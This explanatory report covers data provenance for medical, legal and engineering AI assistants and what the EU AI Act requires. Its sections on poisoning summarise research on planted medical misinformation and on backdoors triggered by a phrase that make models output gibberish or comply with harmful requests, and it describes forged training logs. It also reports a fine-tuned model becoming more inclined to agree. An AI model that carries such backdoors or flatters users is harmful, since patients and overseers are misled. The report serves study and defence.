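# Data provenance for medical, legal and engineering AI assistants: what regulators ask and what developers can certify

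## What data a specialist assistant rests on, and what provenance means

Data provenance is the history of data: where it came from, who handled it, under what rights, and what they did to it. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013), a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) document, defines it as information about the "entities, activities, and people involved in producing a piece of data or thing". People use that information to judge whether the data is reliable.

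Data provenance has become a pressing question for specialist assistants, meaning AI systems sold or used for medical, legal or engineering work. Hospitals want to know whether drug advice is based on current guidelines, and publishers whether anyone copied their journals. Regulators in the EU and the US increasingly ask developers where their data came from and how they prepared it.

The developer of a specialist assistant usually starts from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company (the model maker) has already trained, and adds specialist data to it. The finished assistant therefore depends on several bodies of data, or data layers. Different companies chose these layers and different people can inspect them, so questions about where the data came from are awkward to answer.

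### The layers, from pretraining text to test set

Pretraining text is the first layer and by far the largest. The model maker gathers trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), much of it from the web, and trains the model to predict each next token. The model maker alone chooses this text, and usually nobody else can see it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models. The average score was 15% on five questions about the properties of the training data, such as its size, its mix of subjects and whether a third party has access to it, and eight companies scored zero. The average was 31% on questions about how companies acquired their data, though only IBM named its licensed sources. IBM scored full marks on both sets of questions, so the other companies are at least partly choosing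 not to disclose this information.

Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, does not reveal the text it was trained on. According to *MeditronFO* (2026), the pretraining data is undisclosed for every major open-weight model on which earlier medical projects built, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The exceptions are Apertus, OLMo-2 and EuroLLM, the three lesser-known, fully open families that the MeditronFO project adapted for medicine. Papers also differ on what counts as disclosed. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) treats the training data of the first LLaMA as publicly accessible, while *MeditronFO* lists it as undisclosed. Either description is defensible, because Meta named the model's public data sources but did not release the assembled corpus.

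The next stage is continued pretraining, in which the developer repeats the next-token training on specialist text. The amount of text varies widely. One corpus of clinical guidelines used to train the medical model Med-Llama-3 holds 38,000 documents and 117 million tokens. According to *ChipAlign* (2024), the chip-design assistant in *ChipNeMo* (2023) started from Llama 2 and was trained on 24 billion tokens of design documents and code. The medical corpus in *MedXIAOHE* (2026) holds about 640 billion tokens, including 280 billion from licensed books and papers. The developer chooses this text and can read all of it, but a publisher's licence may prevent the developer from sharing it.

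In practice, the stages overlap. *Sage-Med* (2026) describes continued pretraining on 83.8 million records, followed by a middle stage of 28.1 million that mixed medical tasks with samples of the earlier records and general science. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that Google trained on the original mixture behind its Gemma models alongside new medical images. Google could do this because it makes both models. A developer working on somebody else's model cannot mix in the original training text without access to it.

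Instruction and preference examples then turn a text predictor into an assistant. An instruction example pairs a request with a good answer, and a preference example marks the better of two answers. This set is small (about 57,000 examples for ChipNeMo, some from a public collection of chats), and the developer can read every example. But the model maker has often already trained the model on its own examples, which are as hidden as the pretraining text. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024) suggested that the instruction tuning behind Mixtral-Instruct and Llama 3 was hard to replicate, and the paper's legal models followed general instructions slightly less well.

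Synthetic data is text that other models generate for training. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) lists Asclepius, a set of 158,114 examples built around clinical notes with the help of GPT-3.5. The developer chooses the generator, writes the prompts and can read every output, but cannot see the generator's training data. In *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026), a model with 14 billion parameters was trained on text that four generator models produced from Brazil's clinical guidelines. It beat every frontier model in the comparison by more than 6 points on a test about those guidelines. The same training also raised its rate of agreement from 49.9% to 58.9%. The guidelines contain no such habit, and it may have come from generated text that leaned towards affirmation.

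The retrieval library is the set of documents, stored outside the model's weights, that the assistant searches when it answers. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025) built such a system using the guidelines of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in the UK. The library is the easiest layer to account for because a developer can list, date and replace every document in it overnight, and users can often read the passage behind an answer. However, the search component may have training data of its own, as in *ChipNeMo*, where the team tuned it on chip-design text. The model's answers may also depart from the retrieved documents. The Brazilian model partly overrode the retrieved evidence until a further round of training corrected it.

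The last kind of data is the test set, the questions with known answers that the developer uses to measure the assistant. The model should not be trained on it. If the questions or answers are also in the training data, which specialists call contamination, a good score may reflect memorization. The developer controls the test set but cannot compare it with pretraining text that it cannot read, and none of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored discloses the overlap between its training and evaluation data. Borrowed tests are especially risky because the model may already have been trained on them. For example, the training data in Google's earlier *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) includes 182,806 questions from Indian medical entrance exams, a collection that many other teams use as a benchmark.

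### An invented clinical assistant

A hypothetical company sells an assistant that answers hospital doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment. It buys a foundation model from a developer that has published the size of the pretraining corpus but nothing about its contents.

| Data layer | Amount (invented) | Who controls it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | 15 trillion tokens | Model maker | Model maker |
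| Continued pretraining | 2 billion tokens of journals and guidelines | Developer | Developer, and outsiders where licences allow |
| Instruction and preference examples | 40,000, written by clinicians | Developer | Developer, and anyone it admits |
| Synthetic data | 100,000 examples | Developer, within what the generator can write | Developer sees the examples, but not the generator's training data |
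| Retrieval library | 60,000 documents | Developer | Developer, and users for the passages cited |
| Test set | 3,000 cases | Developer | Developer, and anyone it admits |

The developer chose 2 billion tokens and the model maker 15 trillion, so the developer chose about 0.013% as much text, or one token for every 7,500. Counting the other layers barely changes this. If the 140,000 examples average 500 tokens, they add 70 million. If the library's documents are as long as those in the Med-Llama-3 guidelines corpus, about 3,100 tokens each, they add about 185 million, which brings the total to 0.015%. Even a corpus on the scale of *MedXIAOHE*'s would reach only about 4%.

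The developer's text shapes the answers far more than its percentage of the training text suggests, because it arrives late in training and bears directly on clinical questions. The percentage does measure how much of the text the developer can vouch for from its own knowledge. The developer knows only the size of the rest, which does not establish where it came from. W3C's *PROV primer* illustrates the distinction with an image, whose size is metadata but not provenance.

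### Five claims under one word

W3C also observes that people want different things from provenance. In disputes about AI training data, the word covers at least five claims, and evidence for one rarely supports another.

Origin is the claim that an item came from a particular source, for example that this guideline is the one NICE published on this date. Rights is the claim that the developer may use the item for this purpose, and a subscription to read a journal is not enough to establish that. Integrity is the claim that nobody has altered the item since, or that a log records every change. Fitness is the claim that the item suits the task. Completeness is the claim that the developer used only these items.

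Suppose the invented developer's library holds a 2015 guideline on blood thinners. The file is authentic, the licence covers it, and the text matches the original exactly, so its origin, rights and integrity are all sound. It is still unfit for use on a hospital ward because the issuing body has since replaced it.

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for this kind of checking, distinguishes verification from validation. Verification confirms that a claim about past events is true, while validation confirms that a claim is plausible for an intended future use. Origin, integrity and completeness need verification, but fitness needs validation, which takes clinical judgement and has to be redone when the use changes. Rights fall somewhere between the two, since the licence is a fact but lawyers have to interpret it.

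### Why completeness is the hardest to prove

For the other claims the developer can produce the item in question and let someone examine it. Completeness concerns items that nobody has produced.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme in which a company gives an examiner a transcript of training containing the data, the code and copies of the model saved along the way. One test relies on a model briefly overfitting to text it has just seen, so declared text should leave a trace at the point in training where the company says it was used. The test cannot find undeclared text, because the examiner does not know what to look for. When Choi and colleagues added undeclared data to one segment of a small GPT-2 model's training, the test showed no difference.

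Re-running that segment did expose the addition. Re-running everything would expose almost any addition, but a government that did so routinely would need as much computing power as all the AI developers it audits combined. The examiner therefore has to sample, which makes small additions easier to miss. Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments and the examiner re-runs ten at random. If the company hid data in 100 of them, the chance of hitting at least one is about 65%. If it hid data in a single segment, the chance is 1%. Some additions leave a visible jump in the model's weights, which the examiner can use to decide which segments to check, but Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss modest additions in a few segments. The method also cannot yet detect copyright violations or a planted backdoor.

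A deeper objection is that a training log may not settle the matter even if the examiner checks every line. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that different batches of data can change a model in almost exactly the same way. A company could therefore replace a patient's record in the log with other records and present a history that leads to the same model. The paper concluded that nobody can use such a log to formally prove that particular data was absent from training. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) tested the known forgeries and found that the substituted batches produced errors often several orders of magnitude larger than ordinary hardware noise, so an examiner who recomputes the steps would notice. This convincingly answers existing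 attacks, but it does not rule out better ones, and it assumes that training began from random weights.

A specialist assistant never meets that assumption. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a way to cheat in which a developer trains first on a private dataset, then on declared data, and shows the examiner only the second stage. Anyone who builds on another developer's model normally works in the same order, and the undeclared data is the 15 trillion tokens used to train that model.

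*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed proving that a dataset was not used as an unsolved problem. The best progress since then is in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), which describes software that runs alongside training. At every step, the software records fingerprints of the data and the model's parameters and links them to the previous record. It also replays a random sample of steps to check that the declared data produced the change in parameters. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, replaying 1% of steps caught undeclared data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research associates with effective poisoning. Training took at most 19% longer in the paper's main tests. An examiner with access to the model and the data can also ask whether a particular text was absent.

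This closes much of the gap that Choi and colleagues left, but only from when the recording starts. Nobody can add it to a finished training run, and the examiner must hold and trust the starting model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) surveys cryptographic proofs of training, which have a similar reach. The natural place to begin using them is fine-tuning, where a small add-on changes and the large base model stays fixed. So the invented developer could in principle prove that it added only its own text and examples to the bought-in model, if the method holds up at that model's size. It could prove nothing about the model's earlier training data. The retrieval library is the exception, because its index on a given day is a complete list of its documents.

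### Record, attestation, audit and certification

A developer can support any of these claims with four quite different kinds of assurance, and sales documents tend to blur them.

A record is something that people or software produce while doing the work, such as a download log, a licence or a list of deleted duplicates. An attestation is a signed statement that something is true, such as a model maker's letter promising that it obtained its pretraining text lawfully. Others may be unable to check it. ISO/IEC uses the word more broadly, for any statement that requirements have been shown to be met. In its vocabulary, a company's statement about itself is a declaration, and certification is an attestation by an independent third party. Under the standard, an attestation is not in itself a legal guarantee.

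An audit is an examination of evidence against stated criteria. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary page of the EU's railway agency, reproduces the ISO definition, under which auditors must not be responsible for what they examine, though they may work for the same company. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) sorts audits by who audits whom. If the invented developer's safety staff check its data team, that is a first-party audit. If the developer examines the model maker as its supplier, that is a second-party audit, and it needs the model maker's cooperation. A third-party audit is done by an independent body and can lead to certification, a formal finding that a system or an organisation meets a stated standard. A certificate for the way a company manages data does not certify any particular dataset.

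ERA's *Audit evidence* quotes an ISO definition that requires audit evidence to be verifiable. An auditor can verify that the model maker signed the letter, but would need records that only the model maker holds to verify whether the 15 trillion tokens were lawfully obtained.

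## Judging how faults in the data reach the answers, and whether testing catches them

Only the model maker can read most of the text a specialist assistant is built on. How much this matters depends on whether faults in the text change the advice a doctor or lawyer receives, and whether ordinary testing would reveal the change. Researchers have studied both questions, mainly in medicine. Some planted false material, while others looked at everyday faults such as retracted papers.

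### Planted misinformation

Data poisoning means placing harmful material in training data so that the model learns from it. Alber, Yang and colleagues simulated such an attack on medical text in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US government patient-safety service AHRQ PSNet. The dataset was the Pile, a large public collection of text. NYU Langone, the New York health system where the team works, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

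*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review article, reports that data poisoning caused a 4.8% rise in harmful completions under adversarial prompts. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change, so a hospital could not have used them to tell the poisoned model from the clean one. The rise is fairly modest, and because it comes from a simulation with hostile prompts, it is weak evidence of how often a doctor asking ordinary questions would get harmful advice.

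The team also built a defence that needs no access to the training data. It compares an answer's claims with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of accepted relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. In the simulation it caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and roughly four in five of its warnings were correct. Both figures would probably be lower in a hospital. Harmful answers should be much rarer there than in a simulated attack, so false alarms would make up more of the warnings, and the check can only assess relationships that the graph contains.

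For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a 0.001% share is 150 million tokens, which an attacker would struggle to place. If poisoning always required a fixed share, the size of the largest training sets would offer some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, drawn mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. These were meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and behave normally otherwise.

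The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage that a developer controls. The backdoor made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. So a developer who receives a bad batch of examples from a contractor cannot count on diluting it with good ones. The poisoned model also did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one.

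The experiments do not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a medical assistant's drug advice. The behaviour tested, producing gibberish after a trigger, is simple, and nothing else in the training text contradicts it, whereas a false claim about a drug has to compete with many correct ones. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters. In one experiment the backdoor slowly faded as the model continued to train on clean text. The study did not test whether backdoors survive the instruction and preference training that every specialist assistant later goes through, and earlier research on that point is inconclusive.

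### Retracted papers and duplicated scans

Faulty data can reach a model without an attacker. When a journal retracts a paper, copies remain in web archives, training sets and retrieval libraries. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open-weight models, working offline, about 161 prominent retracted articles. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended, so that data could have included the retractions. The models still described between 82% and 88% of the articles as not retracted. When a model did identify a retraction, its explanation was usually wrong. Only about 0.1% of answers about sound articles wrongly described them as retracted.

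The three models also tended to fail together, and all of them missed the same 125 articles. Thelwall attributes the agreement to information in their training data, which probably overlaps. A second model therefore does not give a developer an independent check on the first.

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes two earlier experiments that support the same conclusion. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted ones by the German researcher Joachim Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly marked almost 18% of Boldt's sound papers as retracted. They made the same mistake with only about 4.5% of papers by other researchers called J. Boldt, so they seem to have judged partly by reputation. In the other experiment, Thelwall and colleagues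 asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 articles that had been retracted, or flagged by journals or critics. They submitted each article 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned the problem.

Tools built for finding research do not reliably identify retracted articles. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues gave nine free tools five tasks on each of 15 retracted articles in the summer of 2025. ChatGPT 5 did best, completing all five tasks correctly for eight articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for scientific work, did so for none. In overviews of a topic, SciSpace presented a retracted article without warning in eight of 15 cases, and Microsoft Copilot in two. OpenEvidence, an assistant for health professionals that the team assessed separately, gave good overviews but was poor at identifying retractions.

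The sample was small, and the companies have since updated many of these products. The studies measured what chatbots report about papers and did not follow patients whose doctors relied on the answers. But retractions are public, so a developer can check the status of every paper in its library before release instead of relying on the model to identify retracted ones.

Models built during the COVID-19 pandemic are an earlier example of good test scores concealing faults. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020; journal version 2021), Roberts and colleagues reviewed models that used chest X-rays and CT scans to diagnose the disease or predict its course. They found 2,212 studies and examined the 61 that passed their quality screening. None of the models was of potential clinical use, because of flawed methods or underlying biases.

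Duplicated and mislabelled public datasets were part of the problem. Suppose the same patient's scan is in two public collections, and a team trains its model on one and tests it on the other. The test then includes a scan from the training data, which inflates the score. A record of where each scan came from would reveal the overlap, but the score alone would not. The review found no usable models, but it covered several kinds of flaw in an older type of model, so that result does not measure the damage from bad datasets alone.

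### Contamination in medical and legal tests

Duplicated scans are a form of contamination. The problem is much larger for language models because developers train them on so much of the web, where many exam questions and court judgments are freely available.

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) looked for signs that twelve models had been trained on test questions, using 2,576 public questions written for or in the style of medical exams. Each model was shown only the answer choices and asked to write the missing question. The best models produced a match about a quarter of the time. This suggests that those questions were in their training data, although a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive answer choices.

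On average, the models correctly answered 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others. When the researchers withheld the choices and asked for free-text answers, the gap roughly doubled, to 14.5 points. Even the top model reconstructed only 26.8% of the questions, so if the entire 7.4-point gap came from memory, it would have added about 2 points to that model's overall score. The true figure could be lower, because easy questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct, or higher, because a model may have seen questions it cannot reconstruct. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that no direct measure exists without the training data.

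New questions avoid the problem. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected real cases every week from online medical communities where verified physicians had replied. Of 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases that appeared after their training data ended than on the full set, by at most 3.99 points. The paper treats this as confirmation of contamination risks, but outdated medical knowledge could also lower the scores. Six models given access to medical sources recovered between 14% and all of the score they had lost on the January 2026 cases, so missing knowledge explains much of the drop for some models.

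Legal tests show a similar mixture. In CaseHOLD, a widely used benchmark, a model must choose which of five court holdings completes a passage from a US judicial opinion. In *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, Arvin (2025) replaced every case name and citation with a fictitious one to prevent models from recognizing the case. GPT-4o's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.744 to 0.728. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports a comparable test on three newer models, which lost between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points. But when given only the citation from the passage, these models still chose correctly 45% to 71% of the time, against 20% by chance. Their training had clearly left them with information about many of the cases, but they mostly did not need it to answer.

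A model can show little leakage on average and still make some predictions entirely from memory. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) examined models asked to predict events using only information from before a set date. Legal predictions showed the least leakage of later information on average, because precedent and procedural history usually settle the outcome. The exception was an appeal over disability benefits that a US court decided in January 2018, where the model predicted the result with certainty only because it had memorized the ruling.

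Legal benchmark questions sometimes contain the answer. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied tests built from court registries in five European countries, in which a model reads a decision and identifies, for example, the type of court or document. A simple keyword search scored 96% on one Dutch task where guessing gives 50%. When Ovcharov masked the telltale words, one model's accuracy fell from 100% to 52%, while Claude Sonnet 5, which had looked equally good before the masking, was almost unaffected.

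Most of these clues belong to the documents, since a judgment names the court that issued it, but one came from how the data was collected. Every Lithuanian decision came with a header from the court's web portal that stated the type of case, and removing it cut the keyword search's score on one task from 75% to 49%. The test set therefore needs a provenance record too.

Removing leaked clues does not always lower the score much. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026), which covered UK Employment Tribunal rulings, found that models trained without the clues did almost as well as models trained with them. A developer cannot tell in advance how far the score will fall, so it has to run the comparison.

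### The case for testing the assistant and ignoring its data

The main objection to provenance rules is that regulators should test the finished assistant and ignore the data used to build it. The competency-based proposal from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medical regulator, leans toward this approach.

Patients and clients see only the assistant's answers. An incomplete list of training sources seems to do them no harm if those answers are good, and even a perfect list doesn't make up for bad ones. Testing the answers also covers faults from every source, including a badly written prompt or a broken search function, and a regulator can apply the same test to any model, however much its maker discloses. Provenance rules could push developers to spend money on paperwork about pretraining text that they cannot verify.

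Good evidence shows that clean data does not guarantee good answers. Yan and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to classify the causes of failure in the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of several leading models. Gaps in knowledge and invented facts each explained at most about 8% of failures. Between 35% and 48% came from neglecting the patient's circumstances, such as another illness or a reason to avoid a drug, and a further 22% to 32% came from applying guidelines too generally. A developer could document every guideline in its library without preventing either kind of error. In another example, training the Brazilian model from the previous section on text generated from official guidelines also made it more inclined to agree.

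Knowing what a model was trained on would not necessarily reveal poisoned documents either. A model maker could truthfully list every website it used and still miss 250 bad documents among billions of good ones. Consistent with this, the defence that Alber and colleagues proposed checks the model's answers rather than its training data.

### What tests of the assistant miss

The first reply is that testing can miss rare failures. Suppose the invented clinical assistant gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 questions, and its developer tests it on 3,000 representative cases. The chance that the test includes even one failure is about 26%. If hospitals ask it a million questions a year, it will give dangerous advice about 100 times a year. Even if it passed all 3,000 cases, the developer could conclude only, at the usual 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000.

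A larger test would help detect failures that occur at random but not a backdoor, because a million questions without the trigger phrase would reveal no more about it than 3,000. The poisoned models in both poisoning studies passed standard benchmarks, which is the best direct evidence that testing alone is not enough. Supporters of testing can argue that a regulator should also require continuous monitoring of real answers. Monitoring would catch some rare failures, but only after the first patients had received the advice.

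The evidence supports the second reply, that contamination makes scores unreliable unless the training data is known, mainly for public benchmarks. On these, nobody can fully separate memory from ability without the data, although the measured effect on average scores has usually been a few points or less. Private or newly written questions largely remove the problem. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), for example, generated a new set of tax-law problems because its authors suspected that models had memorized the existing one. To use new questions, a tester needs to know only when the training data ended, and Yan and colleagues used the model's release date when its maker had not disclosed that date. So contamination is a strong reason to distrust public benchmarks, but a weaker reason to demand a complete account of the pretraining text.

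Data records can help explain a test score. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer choices, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Google's MedGemma models, the only specialized medical models tested, had the two largest drops, of 40.0 and 37.6 points. The training data that Google disclosed for MedGemma includes multiple-choice exam questions, which may have taught the models to use answer choices well, but doctors won't provide answer choices when they ask questions. This explanation is tentative, because the smaller MedGemma's drop was close to average on one of the three question sets. A developer could not offer even a tentative explanation of this kind for a model whose training data is undisclosed.

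None of these studies compares assistants built under provenance rules with assistants built without them, so the evidence for such rules is indirect. The case for them is stronger for the fine-tuning examples and the retrieval library, which the developer can read, than for pretraining text. A list of pretraining sources would probably reveal few of the faults described here, and a regulator would learn more from new test questions and monitoring. But if one of the 60,000 documents in the invented assistant's retrieval library is a retracted drug trial, a developer with a proper list can find it by checking each entry against a database of retractions, while a test of 3,000 cases may never involve that document.

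## Finding the duties that apply under the EU AI Act

How much a developer must document about its data under EU law depends mainly on whether its assistant is a high-risk system. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places its strictest duties short of a ban on these systems. Most of those duties apply to the "provider", usually the company that sells the system under its own name. For a specialist assistant, the provider is normally the developer. The model maker has separate duties under Article 53.

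The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It postponed the high-risk duties and moved some rules, but kept almost all of the data requirements. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council followed on 29 June, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026.

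### Which assistants are high-risk

An assistant can be high-risk because of product law or because of the use it is sold for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions for the product route. The AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I. That law must require an independent body to assess the product before sale.

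Most AI medical devices meet both conditions. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the great majority, including software that supports clinical decisions, need assessment by a notified body. This is an organisation authorised in the EU to check that a product meets the law before sale. The exceptions are mainly low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves. The invented clinical assistant supports clinical decisions, so its developer should expect it to be high-risk.

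Annex III lists the uses that make other systems high-risk. For lawyers, the relevant entry is point 8(a), which covers AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case, as well as similar uses in arbitration and other dispute resolution outside the courts. The European Commission considers tools for the parties and their lawyers to be outside this entry, because a party's lawyer does not act on the court's behalf. A research assistant sold only to law firms is therefore not high-risk under point 8(a), regardless of the quality of its case law. The same assistant is high-risk if the developer sells it to judges and it selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case. A keyword search engine is not high-risk, even if judges use it. *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of examples from the Commission, lists software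 that drafts judgments as high-risk but excludes software that only transcribes hearings.

For engineers, the main entry is point 2, which covers safety components in the operation of roads, digital networks and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the draft guidelines, AI counts as a safety component here only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm, as AI that monitors pressure in a drinking-water network does, and only if a member state has designated the operator as critical. Software that only informs, supports or optimises does not count. That would exclude an assistant that helps a design engineer find a clause in a standard or check a calculation, even though a mistake there could later cause a bridge to collapse.

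The draft is less clear about maintenance. It treats AI that detects worn parts as a possible safety component. But its examples exclude a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, because the existing safety systems work independently of the tool. A developer selling to a utility would need to know what happens when the developer's software fails.

Engineering software can also be high-risk through product law if it forms part of a regulated product such as a lift or a pressure vessel. An assistant used only to design the lift is not part of it. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A of Annex I, which also covers lifts and pressure vessels, to Section B, where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028. Medical devices stayed in Section A.

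A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which the developer sets in its instructions, technical documents and sales material. Sales claims can therefore change the developer's legal duties, but promising that a professional will check every answer does not change the classification. Multi-purpose tools such as Microsoft Copilot or the legal assistant Harvey are harder to classify. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user of such a tool defines its purpose and may take on the provider's duties by choosing a high-risk use. Under that reading, a court that set up a general chatbot to draft judgments could become responsible for data it did not help collect.

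A system on the Annex III list can be exempt from high-risk classification if it does not profile people and only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task or improves work that a person has already finished. The developer must document why it considers the system exempt and register the system.

Most of these boundaries come from draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026 and opened for comment until 23 July. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported in *Draft high-risk guidelines* that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Neither version is legally binding. The general part, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

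### Article 10, point by point

Article 10 governs the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. Developers use validation data to choose the system's settings. The article's second paragraph requires data practices that suit the system's intended purpose and lists eight matters they must cover. The table summarises the amended text from the European Commission's *Article 10* and applies it to the invented clinical assistant.

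| Point | What it covers | What the invented developer might record |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Design choices | Why it trained on journals and guidelines instead of patient records |
| (b) | How the data was collected and where it came from; for personal data, why it was first collected | The publisher and download date of each guideline; whether a hospital first took any patient notes for treatment or for research |
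| (c) | Preparation, such as labelling, cleaning and updating | Which duplicates it deleted, and which clinicians wrote and checked the 40,000 examples |
| (d) | Assumptions about what the data represents | That published guidelines reflect good practice in the hospitals that will use the assistant |
| (e) | Whether enough suitable data is available | How many documents deal with rare diseases |
| (f) | Biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or cause unlawful discrimination | Whether the sources neglect pregnant or very old patients |
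| (g) | Steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases | Extra cases for these patients, and a separate test score for each group |
| (h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to deal with them | Missing guidance on children, and a decision to obtain it or exclude that use |

Article 10 deals mostly with origin and fitness, two of the five claims that provenance can cover. On rights, it requires developers to record only the original purpose of collecting personal data. A developer could satisfy point (b) with an accurate record of journals that it had no licence to copy, although copyright law would still apply. The record of cleaning and labelling helps establish integrity, but Article 10 does not require proof that nobody altered the files afterwards.

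The third paragraph sets the quality standard. Datasets must be relevant and sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. Summaries, including the one on the Commission's own page, often omit the qualifier. The qualifier matters because no medical corpus is free of errors, and an absolute rule would exclude every assistant. Even with it, a developer that never made the easy check of its journal articles for retractions could hardly argue that it had done its best. The qualifier does not apply to "relevant", so effort alone won't excuse a dataset that has little to do with the task.

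Article 10 requires data to be "complete" in the sense that it covers what the intended purpose needs. The developer does not have to prove that it used no other data, which "complete" also implies in disputes about training data.

Under the fourth paragraph, the data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system, including its geography. Before selling an assistant trained mainly on British guidelines to Portuguese hospitals, a developer would need to do more than translate it, because the available drugs and usual referral routes may differ.

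Article 10 covers only training, validation and testing data, so it surprisingly leaves out an assistant's retrieval library unless the developer also trains or tests on it. On this wording, the 60,000 documents that most directly shape the invented assistant's answers fall outside the Act's main data rule. The Act's general requirements on risk management and accuracy still cover the whole system, so a library full of outdated guidelines would cause legal trouble under those requirements, even though Article 10 does not require a record of each document in it.

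### Sensitive data and Article 4a

Points (f) and (g) require checks for bias, which often depend on knowing people's ethnicity, health or religion. EU data protection law treats these as special categories of personal data and generally forbids companies from processing them. Article 10(5) used to contain an exception for bias checks. The Omnibus replaced it with a wider exception in a new Article 4a.

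Before using the data to correct bias, the developer must establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must then limit re-use, protect the data with measures such as pseudonyms, control and document access, and keep the data from all other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and record why it needed the data.

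These rules protect patients but make a bias check harder to verify later. If the hypothetical developer compares its assistant's advice across ethnic groups, an auditor a year later may find the results but not the data behind them. The developer should therefore keep a full account of the method and the scores, without anything that identifies a patient.

The old exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers providers of other AI systems and models, and organisations that use AI, so the developer of a law firm's assistant may rely on it even where Article 10 does not apply. It does not require them to check for bias. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies urged in January 2026 that any processing for this purpose remain strictly necessary. The final text applies that condition to everyone. Article 4a already applies, so developers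 can use it to look for bias before the high-risk duties begin.

### What Annex IV requires on paper

A developer must demonstrate compliance in technical documentation, and Annex IV lists the minimum contents. For training data, the developer must give a general description of the datasets, including their provenance, scope and main characteristics, and explain how it obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned the data. For validation and test data, it must describe the main characteristics. In *Data requirements under the EU AI Act* (2026), VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, also reads the annex as calling for version control and traceability throughout the data's life.

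A general description is much less detailed than a list of every document. It is closer to an attestation than to a record, and its value depends on the logs and licences that support it, which a notified body may ask to see. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.

### Whether Article 10 reaches pretraining text

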